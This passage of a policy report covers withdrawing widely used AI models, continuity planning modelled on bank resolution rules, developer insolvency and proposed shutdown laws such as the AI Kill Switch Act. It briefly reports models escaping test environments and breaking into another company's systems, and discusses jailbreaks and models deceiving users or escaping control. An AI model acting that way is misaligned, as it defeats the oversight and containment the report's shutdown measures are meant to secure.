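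Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit does not require anyone to judge whether safety has improved enough, which is hard to do objectively with current risk assessment methods. It would also apply to companies that believe their own models are safe.

Competition law is a separate obstacle. A company can generally decide on its own to produce less, but an agreement between competitors to restrict production can be illegal. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

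The known pauses of 2026 are poor evidence of such an agreement, because the companies stopped at different times and for different reasons, and in August Anthropic publicly said it did not need to follow OpenAI. The suit could still make executives more careful about discussing a joint pause, including the technical details they would need to settle, such as a common threshold. A developer that follows its own published policy runs less legal risk, but it loses ground to competitors that don't pause.

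Banks do not have to choose between those two risks, because the law gives each bank the same duty to monitor its indicators and none needs an agreement with a competitor. A similar law for AI developers would remove most of the antitrust problem and much of the competitive disadvantage within one country. OpenAI supports both joint action by companies and government intervention, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Even if Congress passed such a law, it would not bind developers in China, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

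## Keeping critical functions running when a widely used AI model is withdrawn

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, people could still use ChatGPT. Withdrawing a model is harder on the hospitals, software firms and public agencies that may have built it into their work. Bank regulators' work on critical functions and operational continuity offers a method for planning a withdrawal that the developer can schedule. If a model is too dangerous to leave running, the method helps only users who already have a substitute ready.

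### How regulators decide what is critical

The test comes from the FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013). A function is critical if a bank performs it for outsiders and its sudden loss would probably harm them seriously, spread trouble to other firms or undermine confidence in the market. The SRB uses an almost identical definition from EU law. Authorities work through three steps:

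1. They assess the harm from a sudden loss, including who relies on the function, how quickly a disruption would hurt them, and whether the damage would spread.
2. They look for substitutes. They ask whether other providers could take on the customers and would want to, and how long the move would take. Customised products and regulatory approvals slow it down.
3. They consider the particular bank. A function may be critical at a bank with half the market and unimportant at one with a hundredth of it.

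Timing matters in the first two steps. If a bank stops making long-term loans, borrowers may not feel the effect for a while, so other lenders have time to step in. But if it stops processing payments, its customers are affected immediately, before another provider can take over.

The FSB treats criticality as a matter of degree and notes that substitutes may be harder to find in a general crisis than when one bank fails alone. It also warns customers not to rely more heavily on a function just because authorities have labelled it critical. A hospital would make the same mistake if it treated an AI developer's continuity plan as a promise that the model would always be available.

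### The services beneath a critical function

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has binding *Operational Continuity* rules. They apply to banks with more than £10 billion in assets, and to some smaller ones that hold large deposits or look after clients' securities.

The PRA's *Ensuring operational continuity in resolution* (2021) explains how banks should comply. A bank starts with a map of its shared services, like the one Wells Fargo had to improve. The map also covers the terms of each service and the equipment and data it uses, and the bank updates it at least once a year.

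Under the bank's contracts, a supplier may not end, suspend or materially change a critical service because the bank is in financial trouble or resolution, as long as the bank keeps paying. If the authorities then sell part of the bank, a transitional service agreement lets that part keep using the old systems temporarily. Nobody can write this agreement in full before the crisis, so the bank has to keep the prices, service standards and list of dependencies needed for it up to date.

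If a banking group uses a separate service company, the PRA expects that company to have access to cash or easily sold assets worth at least a sixth of the yearly fixed costs of the services it provides, or two months' worth. The service company should also employ its own senior staff and pay most of their salaries, so that it doesn't lose them when another part of the group fails. If the bank can't show that it would still have access to the technology, data and premises it needs, the PRA may expect it to own or lease them itself.

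The Financial Stability Board (FSB) added a note on digital services to its *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024). A bank's supplier may depend on other suppliers the bank has never dealt with, and a few large providers may serve many banks at once. The FSB accepts that a bank can't always prepare a quick exit from such a service at a reasonable cost.

These contract rules deal with a supplier that wants to stop serving a failing customer. When a developer withdraws a model, the supplier ends service to a healthy customer that has paid its bills. A hospital therefore needs a different clause that sets a notice period and requires the developer to help with the move, with an exception for emergencies. The map and the transitional agreement apply more directly.

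### Sorting the uses of a model

In an invented example, a developer finds a fault in a widely used model. The fault is serious enough to justify withdrawing the model, but not so dangerous that it must stop today. The developer asks its customers how long they could manage without the model and how long they would need to switch to something else. It can then calculate how much notice each use requires:

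notice needed = time to switch − time users can manage without the model (or zero, if the result is negative)

| Use | Harm from sudden loss | Users can manage for | Time to switch | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Slight | 30 days | 1 day | None |
| Hospital, appointment letters | Slight | 14 days | 10 days | None |
| Software firm, writing code | Moderate | 5 days | 3 days | None |
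| Public agency, benefit claims | Serious | 7 days | 21 days | 14 days |
| Hospital, prescription checks | Severe | 2 hours | 10 days | About 10 days |

The withdrawal then follows this sequence:

1. On day 0 the developer announces the withdrawal, accepts no new customers, and switches off the model for consumer chat, appointment letters and code.
2. On day 10 the hospital moves its prescription checks to a substitute, and the developer ends that use.
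3. On day 14 the developer switches the model off completely. The agency holds its claims for a week, until its own substitute is ready on day 21.

The hospital appears twice because the developer has to sort uses rather than customers. How severe the harm is doesn't affect the calculation, but it determines who gets help first. A developer with only a few engineers to spare should assign them to the hospital, even though the agency needs more time.

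The banking test for critical functions needs one change for AI plans. The FSB generally wouldn't call a function critical if its loss hurt only a small number of customers, because the test is about protecting the economy. An AI plan should treat a function as critical even if only one hospital depends on it, since a missed drug interaction can kill a patient without any wider effect.

The table also assumes that substitutes have enough capacity for every user. If the withdrawn model handles 30% of all requests and its rivals have spare computing power for only 10%, two-thirds of its users can't move, however quickly they can switch. The figures are also hard to get. The hospital may have bought its prescription software from a company that sends requests to the model, in which case the developer doesn't know that the hospital depends on its model, and the hospital may not know either.

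### Four withdrawals

Developers' recent withdrawals differed in how much warning users had and what they could use instead.

| Model | Notice | Alternative from the same company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Removed at the launch of GPT-5 | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for paying users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | Other Claude models |
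| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026 | About 4 days | A smaller model, substituted automatically |

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, a popular older model, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users had become attached to the model, which had a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Others told OpenAI they needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas. A substitute has to provide what users valued in the original, even when it is meant to be the better model, as GPT-5 was.

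The second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o was more gradual. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage also doesn't measure how much losing the model mattered to them.

OpenAI also treated groups of customers differently. GPT-4o remained available through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. OpenAI gave business workspaces six more days with the GPT-5 models it was retiring at the same time (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Companies and universities can switch some older models back on for a limited period (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). This resembles the sequence in the example, except that OpenAI sorted customers by account type rather than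 by how much harm losing the model would cause for each use.

Anthropic could not withdraw Claude Fable 5 in stages. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, it received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. This was because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check who its users were, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

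Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software weaknesses, and it argued that other public models could find them too. If so, the withdrawal removed a useful service without reducing the danger much. But Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could check.

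The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, but Axios found it unclear what the company had changed.

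An order aimed at some users became a withdrawal from all of them because the developer couldn't tell which users it covered. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A developer that wants to keep a withdrawn model available to hospitals needs similar records of its customers and how they use the model. The episode was also a fairly easy test, because Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout.

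DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, chose to replace its V4 Pro model without interrupting the service. *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), from the website The AI Downside, describes the company's plan to send every request for V4 Pro to the smaller and much cheaper V4.1 Flash from 14 September. The new model did better on DeepSeek's own tests, but customers who had checked their product against V4 Pro would have at most four days to test the replacement before the switch. For prescription checks, this could be worse than an outage, because staff notice when a system stops but may not notice that it has started to miss a particular drug interaction.

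Developers seldom delete a model when they retire it. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reported that some models keep running behind the scenes and that at least one company stores its old models and "interviews" them before retirement. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which leaves open what would happen to them if the company became insolvent. Developers can use stored weights to bring a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the weights don't help a hospital that relies on the model on the day of the withdrawal unless the developer agrees to run it again.

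### Measures short of a shutdown

A developer can often reduce a danger without removing the whole model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, sets out a range of measures. The approach is borrowed from cybersecurity teams, which prepare for incidents, watch for them, respond and then restore service.

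| Type of measure | Examples | Who keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block suspicious accounts, or admit only approved ones | Everyone else, or only the approved users |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Everyone, but for less work |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs, restrict how far the model can act alone | Everyone, for most tasks |
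| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | Users with permitted tasks |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power, destroy the model, bar its return until an independent review | Nobody |

In one invented scenario, a company raises the hourly limit on requests to its AI model and finds that people are using the model to run a campaign to destabilise a small country. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. Safety-critical customers that aren't yet on the approved list get help moving to other systems. The exception works because the company drew up the list before the incident.

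O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to put these measures into their contracts so that customers would know access could be restricted. They also expected withdrawals to become harder as more businesses came to depend on a model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. Limiting a model's first release can help keep it easy to withdraw. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that had to withdraw a model at that stage would have few customers to move.

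The Fable 5 case involved several of these measures in turn: first full removal, then access for approved organisations, then general access with a restriction. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, Anthropic said that some routine tasks given to the restored model, including coding and debugging, would go to the older Opus 4.8. The 2023 toolkit still describes the available choices well, but Anthropic had to begin with the most drastic one.

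*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on testing models and controlling their release, and neglect how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. It proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure would file their plans for the same set of scenarios. This could reveal conflicts in advance, such as a developer planning to withdraw a model within an hour when a hospital needs ten days to stop relying on it.

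Companies have reasons to resist detailed plans, which limit their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors and mostly benefit others. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for instance with access to public computing resources, and making companies post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

### What makes a fallback dependable

A fallback is a weaker model, a simpler program or a manual procedure that takes over when the main model stops. In the earlier example, if the hospital has already tested an older model for prescription checks and can switch in one hour, it no longer needs ten days' notice. If the agency can switch in five days, it doesn't need notice either. The developer could then turn the model off on day 0 without leaving any user without a working system for longer than they can manage.

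A fallback needs to keep working when the main model fails, and a rival company's product is less independent than it looks. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) reports that all three services had outages within about three hours on 3 September 2026. None of the companies gave a clear cause. The services share some cloud and network providers, and users switching from one service may also have overloaded the next. Claude's Sonnet model kept working while the larger Opus had errors, so some customers would have done better with another model from the same company.

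For a safety withdrawal, a backup from another developer may be better, because two models from one developer may share a weakness and a government order could cover both. O'Brien and colleagues allowed for this by including older versions among the models that a developer may have to pull. A hospital might therefore want an older model for short outages, another company's model for a withdrawal, and pharmacists who still know how to check prescriptions by hand. The third backup corresponds to the PRA's rule on keeping key staff, and it could be the hardest to maintain after years of relying on software.

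Someone also has to test the switch to the fallback. The hospital could run its fallback on a quiet night each quarter, then compare the fallback's error rate and staffing needs with the main model's. A live switch would reveal problems that people can miss in a written plan, as US regulators' test of Citigroup's forecasting tools did.

The FSB acknowledges that preparing customers for an unlikely event may be too expensive. Requiring a tested fallback for consumer chat would make little sense. The case is much stronger for uses like those in the bottom two rows of the example, where users would run out of time before they could switch.

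### When the model has to stop at once

If the model is dangerous, continuity planning conflicts with safety, because each extra day that a hospital can keep using the model may also prolong the risk to everyone else.

Exempting important customers from a withdrawal may not be safe. In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the safeguards on a company's stronger model, which starts to give out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model completely. Safety-critical customers move to weaker systems or human staff.

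Whether an exception to the withdrawal is reasonable depends on where the danger comes from. If criminals are misusing the model, a hospital with well-protected accounts might safely keep it. If the model is deceiving its users or trying to escape control, an exception would leave it running where it could do the most harm.

A rough calculation can help with the choice between a phase-out and an immediate stop:

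expected deaths from a phase-out = days × daily chance of a disaster × deaths in a disaster

Whether a developer should withdraw a dangerous model immediately or phase it out depends partly on how well its users have prepared. Suppose a fault creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected death toll from a 14-day phase-out is then about 140. If an immediate stop would cause 200 deaths in unprepared hospitals, the phase-out looks better. If tested fallbacks would cut those 200 deaths to 5, the developer should stop immediately.

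Nobody would know these numbers precisely, especially in the first hours after discovering a fault, and a developer would be tempted to choose the estimate that kept its product on sale. That is a good reason to decide in advance which kinds of fault require an immediate stop, and to tell critical users that they will get no notice period for those faults. Those users would then know that they need a fallback that works within hours.

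### Why nobody can recall open weights

All of this assumes that the model runs on computers the developer controls. O'Brien and colleagues excluded openly released models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A developer can refuse requests to a model it hosts, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer, which may not know they have a copy.

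A developer that has released a model's weights can still delete the original download, change the licence for later versions and warn users about a fault. Websites can remove their copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. These steps would reach many law-abiding users, but they wouldn't erase the copies on private computers. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to weaken its safeguards, and the developer can't undo that with an update unless those users cooperate. A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release, which is one reason developers need to protect the weights of models they intend to keep closed.

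The problem affects capable models. In June 2026, Axios reported that Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The last dependable chance to prevent the use of such a model comes before its release, so the developer can't count on later withdrawal as a safeguard.

Open-weight models have an advantage for continuity because a hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it if the developer retires the model, raises the price or receives a government order to withdraw it. The copy could be a good fallback for prescription checks, provided the hospital has the computers and staff to run it. But if someone later finds a dangerous fault in the model, the hospital itself has to learn of the fault and switch off its copy.

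## What happens to models and users if an AI developer closes

A frontier AI developer could close because it runs out of money or because its leaders decide the work is too dangerous. In an insolvency, US bankruptcy law would treat the developer's model weights as property to sell for the creditors' benefit, and it does not specifically test whether the buyer could keep a dangerous model safe. A solvent developer would have more freedom to delete its weights or lock them away, but its computing contracts could make it insolvent within a few years of closing.

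### How close the developers are to insolvency

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks close to failing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document Anthropic published before listing its shares in November. The company had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

Anthropic's weak point is its computing commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of those commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time.

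OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Yet in June 2026 it had no debt and was investing only $46 million a quarter in equipment and buildings (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Such low investment suggests that other companies own most of the computers OpenAI uses, and some of those companies may have borrowed to build them. OpenAI filed confidential listing papers that month, at a valuation of $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Parekh expected the listing in 2027 (*AI* newsletter, 2026).

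### A frontier developer in bankruptcy court

A developer that ran out of cash would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets managers keep running a company while they reorganise or sell it. The filing triggers the automatic stay, which stops most creditors from seizing property or pursuing lawsuits. Suppliers generally can't cancel a contract just because the customer has filed. But the developer must pay for the computing it uses after filing, so it would have to find new funding or switch its models off.

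There is little precedent for what would happen to models and users if an AI developer closed. The first prominent AI bankruptcy, that of Builder.ai's parent company in 2025, mainly concerned allegations of fraud, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, covers companies that adapt or rent another company's model and deliberately excludes developers that run their own.

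In *The New Distressed Asset*, the law firm Spencer Fane calls training data and weights "legally radioactive". If the law protects weights at all, it is usually as trade secrets, and only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Baker Donelson warns that companies in distress have often cut their security staff and budgets. A leak during bankruptcy would destroy much of the weights' value and endanger the public, so creditors and the public both have reason to want them kept secure.

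Computing contracts are easier to get out of. The developer can keep the ones it wants and reject the others, which leaves the suppliers of the rejected contracts with claims for damages. If the developer's commitments are as large as Anthropic's, suppliers could become its largest creditors. Some suppliers also compete with the developer. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and builds its own frontier models.

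Someone who holds a licence to a bankrupt company's trade secrets can often keep using them, but a hospital that sends requests to a model has bought a service and may not have that right. The law firm Baker Donelson recommends escrow, in which a third party holds the weights and releases them to the customer if the developer becomes insolvent. Escrow might suit a harmless specialised model. It would be a bad arrangement for a frontier model whose developer keeps the weights closed for safety, because insolvency would give many customers copies at once.

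Safety staff have no special position in bankruptcy. A buyer could take the weights without hiring the people who secure and monitor the model, and those people might leave before the sale. A bankrupt developer would need cash and, in most cases, the court's permission to offer them retention packages like those the FDIC offered at the banks that failed in March 2023.

### What the court could protect when 23andMe sold its data

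23andMe, a genetic-testing company with about 13 million customers, went into Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025. *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the ruling in which the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the company's sale that June, describes an auction that opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won the auction with $256 million, but TTAM, a non-profit created by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million and won a final round.

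More than 30 states initially objected, mostly over privacy, and five still opposed the sale at the end. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data. It also agreed not to share personal information with insurers, to limit future sales, and to pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring. Customers received notice of the sale, and about 1.9 million deleted their accounts during the case.

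The judge could approve a sale on these terms, but wrote that there is "nothing a court can do to ensure that customer data will be protected" once a sale closes. An independent privacy ombudsman had recommended that TTAM accept a duty to use the data only in ways consistent with customers' best interests. The judge refused to impose this duty because nobody had settled who would interpret it, who could enforce it, or which tribunal would hear disputes. After the sale, supervision fell to others, such as Utah's attorney general, who promised to keep monitoring the company (Utah Attorney General's *23andMe Consumer Advisory*).

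The ombudsman also wanted each customer's express consent before the transfer. The judge thought this would probably achieve nothing, since 23andMe could instead reorganise and issue new shares to TTAM. The data would then stay in the company, so no consent would be needed, and reorganising would cost the creditors perhaps $20 million. A rule about selling model weights would have the same gap unless it also covered the sale of the company that holds them.

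The Missouri Attorney General claimed credit for preventing 23andMe from selling the data "to the highest bidder", but TTAM was the highest bidder. The court therefore never had to choose between a careful buyer and a higher bid, which is the choice most likely to matter with a dangerous model. If one company offered $20 billion for a developer's weights and another with much weaker security offered $30 billion, creditors would have a $10 billion incentive to prefer the second. The judge was confident that a bankruptcy court can prevent a miscarriage of justice, which leaves some room to refuse the higher bid, but did not say how far that power goes.

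A law passed in advance would be more dependable. The judge in 23andMe's bankruptcy rejected the company's argument that its permissive privacy policy freed it from state privacy law, and noted that a bankrupt seller must still obey general restrictions on sales of firearms and controlled substances. But the Bankruptcy Code overrides many rules that take property away because its owner is insolvent. A law requiring every buyer of frontier weights to meet a security standard would therefore be more likely to hold up in bankruptcy than a state law or contract that confiscated the weights when the developer went bankrupt.

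### Too big to fail?

In a November 2025 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the company. Leicht recounts in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no bailout, and that Sam Altman backed away from the idea. Altman wrote that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail and other companies would carry on.

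Leicht thinks OpenAI gains more from seeming likely to get a bailout than from actually getting one, because the expectation reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing their support. Large banks have benefited from the same expectation.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* reports a warning from Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, that Microsoft and Meta would feel less pressure to buy chips if OpenAI stumbled. Existing chips are collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so falling demand would reduce their value and leave lenders exposed to losses. Singh still doubted that the government would step in.

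Leicht gives several reasons to expect no bailout. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, unlike the carmakers the US government rescued in 2008–09. Other companies could reuse its data centres, and much of the promised spending hasn't happened yet. AI is also unpopular with voters. The best argument for a rescue would be AI's strategic value, but a collapse would make people doubt that value.

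The comparison with banks mostly supports Leicht. An AI developer's closure is unlikely to set off a run like the one that followed Silicon Valley Bank's failure, because its customers have no deposits to lose and its rivals would gain business. Singh describes a slower process in which investment and the value of collateral fall. That could still cause a recession, but the risk would be a reason to support lenders or the wider economy, and keeping OpenAI open might not prevent a recession. Users who depend on the model would need help whether or not the financial damage spread.

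### The case for nationalisation

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. They argue that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. Such a business might never make a lasting profit even though the public finds it useful.

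Under their plan, research and product development would go to public bodies resembling the US national laboratories, with oversight from Congress. The data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity companies. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries.

Under public ownership, the weights would not have to go to the highest bidder, as they would in a bankruptcy sale. But it would give the government of the day control of a powerful technology, and some readers of Schneier and Sanders objected that the current administration would use it for authoritarian ends. Others said that private buyers would take over what was left without public money. The pay cut might also drive away the people who know how to secure and monitor the models. And the proposal would continue AI development under a new owner, so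 it would not help a developer that wanted its work to stop.

### Closing by choice

Some people worried about extinction from AI argue that a leading developer should close voluntarily. Developers often say that stopping would be pointless because somebody else would build the same thing. Advocates reply that no government could easily ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars because it thought its product might kill everyone. Other developers that say they would prefer to slow down might then find it easier to agree on limits. Advocates concede that this might well fail, but think it has a better chance than racing ahead while doing some safety research.

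The main objection to closing is that rivals would carry on. A less careful company could tell investors that its competitor had closed out of fear of how powerful AI had become, and claim to have a better safety method. It could also hire the departing researchers and rent the computers they had used. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered to hire the company's staff. An acquirer might buy the company before it closed, or the government might demand the weights for military use. The world would also lose the closed company's safety research.

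These objections are strong against a closure that releases everything to the market, but weaker if the developer keeps its weights and methods from competitors and spends its remaining money on safety research. A less drastic option is to stop training stronger models but keep selling the existing ones, which would bring in revenue for as long as customers wanted them.

Investors might sue. Anthropic's directors would have a better defence than most, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its listing document also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported. But Mowshowitz read the same document as ruling out slowing down alone, so shareholders had little reason to expect a closure. (A month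 later Anthropic did delay a training run by itself, though only by six weeks.)

Computing bills may be a bigger obstacle to closure than lawsuits. If Anthropic stopped selling its models, its $131 billion would cover less than two years of payments at the rate due in the year to September 2027. Unless suppliers released it from its contracts or found other customers for the capacity, a voluntary closure would end in bankruptcy, where creditors could press for a sale of any weights that still existed. If the company deleted the weights shortly before bankruptcy, its directors could face claims that they had destroyed its most valuable asset. A developer that wants to be able to close safely therefore needs computing contracts it can afford to end.

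### What a wind-down plan would have to settle

The plan would need to answer at least these questions while the developer is still healthy:

- **Who keeps the weights, or who deletes them?** Deletion has to reach backups and copies at cloud companies, and it ends any chance of studying the model later. A custodian could preserve a sealed copy but becomes a target for theft. The developer should also avoid pledging weights as security for a loan, which would give the lender a claim on them.
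- **How do bidders examine a model?** They can test it on the developer's own computers without receiving a copy. The plan should name the staff who guard the weights until the sale closes.
- **Who watches for misuse?** Monitoring has to continue for as long as the model runs. If a copy may have leaked, somebody needs to keep looking for signs of its use and warn the authorities.
- **What do users hear, and when?** They need time to switch to another model, download their work and delete their data. Deleting a conversation would not remove what a model had already learned from it in training.
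- **Where does the money come from?** The developer has to set it aside before creditors start competing for it.

Suppose a developer plans to close over three months and allows a year to find a custodian for its weights. With invented costs, the reserve might be:

| Task | Cost per month | Months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model for critical users | $150 million | 3 | $450 million |
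| Monitoring for misuse | $10 million | 3 | $30 million |
| Securing the weights | $5 million | 12 | $60 million |
| Notice, support and data deletion | $20 million | 3 | $60 million |
| **Total** | | | **$600 million** |

If the $600 million sat in the developer's ordinary bank account, other creditors could claim it in a bankruptcy. A separate trust would protect it better, if the developer paid in the money well before it got into trouble. For a similar reason, JPMorgan signed its support agreement with its subsidiaries while it was healthy. The estimate also has to be realistic, because a developer that runs out of money in the second month may lose the staff guarding the weights before anyone has agreed to take the weights.

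## Proposals for supervised AI shutdown plans

A developer has little reason to set aside hundreds of millions of dollars for its own closure unless it is required to. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways for governments to supervise how developers stop their models. The main legislative proposals in the United States and Britain would ensure that somebody can switch a model off, but they would not require the developer to write a plan for what happens next and have a regulator judge it, as large US banks must.

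### A living will for AI models

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) explicitly borrows six mechanisms from the post-crisis bank rules and proposes an AI counterpart for each. The counterpart of the living will is "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans". Developers would commit in advance to ways of safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and the planning would expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. For example, a developer might discover that its monitoring software runs on the model it would need to switch off.

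Mehta covers the plans in one row of a table and doesn't specify what a plan must contain, who would review it, or what would happen if it were inadequate. Mehta also notes there that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, and thinks this increases the need for a formal equivalent of a resolution plan.

The rest of the proposal is more detailed, and a shutdown plan could use parts of it. A government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. It would pass each report to a group of specialists with a prepared response, such as isolating a network or revoking access. Exercises would measure how quickly the coordinator assessed a report and how widely developers adopted the fixes. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot covering models that developers use internally. Mehta suggests two US agencies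 for the coordinator's role, but neither has the power to enforce the system.

Mehta also wants stricter safeguards for models that could do more damage, and measures the potential damage with a score:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. Suppose two models each took 100 units of computing power to train and have an autonomy of 0.9. One is connected to few other systems and has a reach of 0.1, so its score is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9. The other has a reach of 0.8 and a score of 72, so its developer would have to do more testing and pay for more independent audits. A supervisor could use the same score to decide which models need the most detailed shutdown plans.

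The weakness is that a model in a closed test environment scores close to zero, and OpenAI's models got out of such environments more than once in 2026. Mehta partly allows for this by giving every highly capable model a minimum reach.

### Supervisors with access and discretion

Mehta leaves open who would judge a shutdown plan. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, proposes a supervisor modelled on those that oversee banks but does not mention shutdown plans. The two proposals would therefore work better together, since the supervisor could judge the plans.

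Under Wills's scheme, a law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, attend meetings and interview staff. They would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good practice among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They could also stagger releases so that safety-critical institutions had time to adapt.

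Wills argues that discretion suits a field where the technology changes quickly and officials know less than the companies. A detailed rule about shutdown plans might be out of date within a year, but a supervisor could ask for a better plan.

Wills also concedes several drawbacks. Companies can pay much higher salaries than governments, so supervisors may lack expertise or become too deferential. Their access to secrets would make them a target for hackers. They might also use their discretion arbitrarily, or leave companies unsure how to comply.

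In 2016, US regulators rejected five banks' living wills without having published the standard for passing. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, could see Credit Suisse's troubles but did not get the bank to carry out its whole recovery plan. An AI supervisor would therefore need clear legal power to make a developer fix its plan, as well as access to the developer, and it should publish what it expects.

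### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most developed US bill on shutdowns is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

The bill applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that provide the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency.

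**What a company must be able to do.** Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring each company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the model down

The list does not mention training, so a company could meet it without being able to pause a training run safely.

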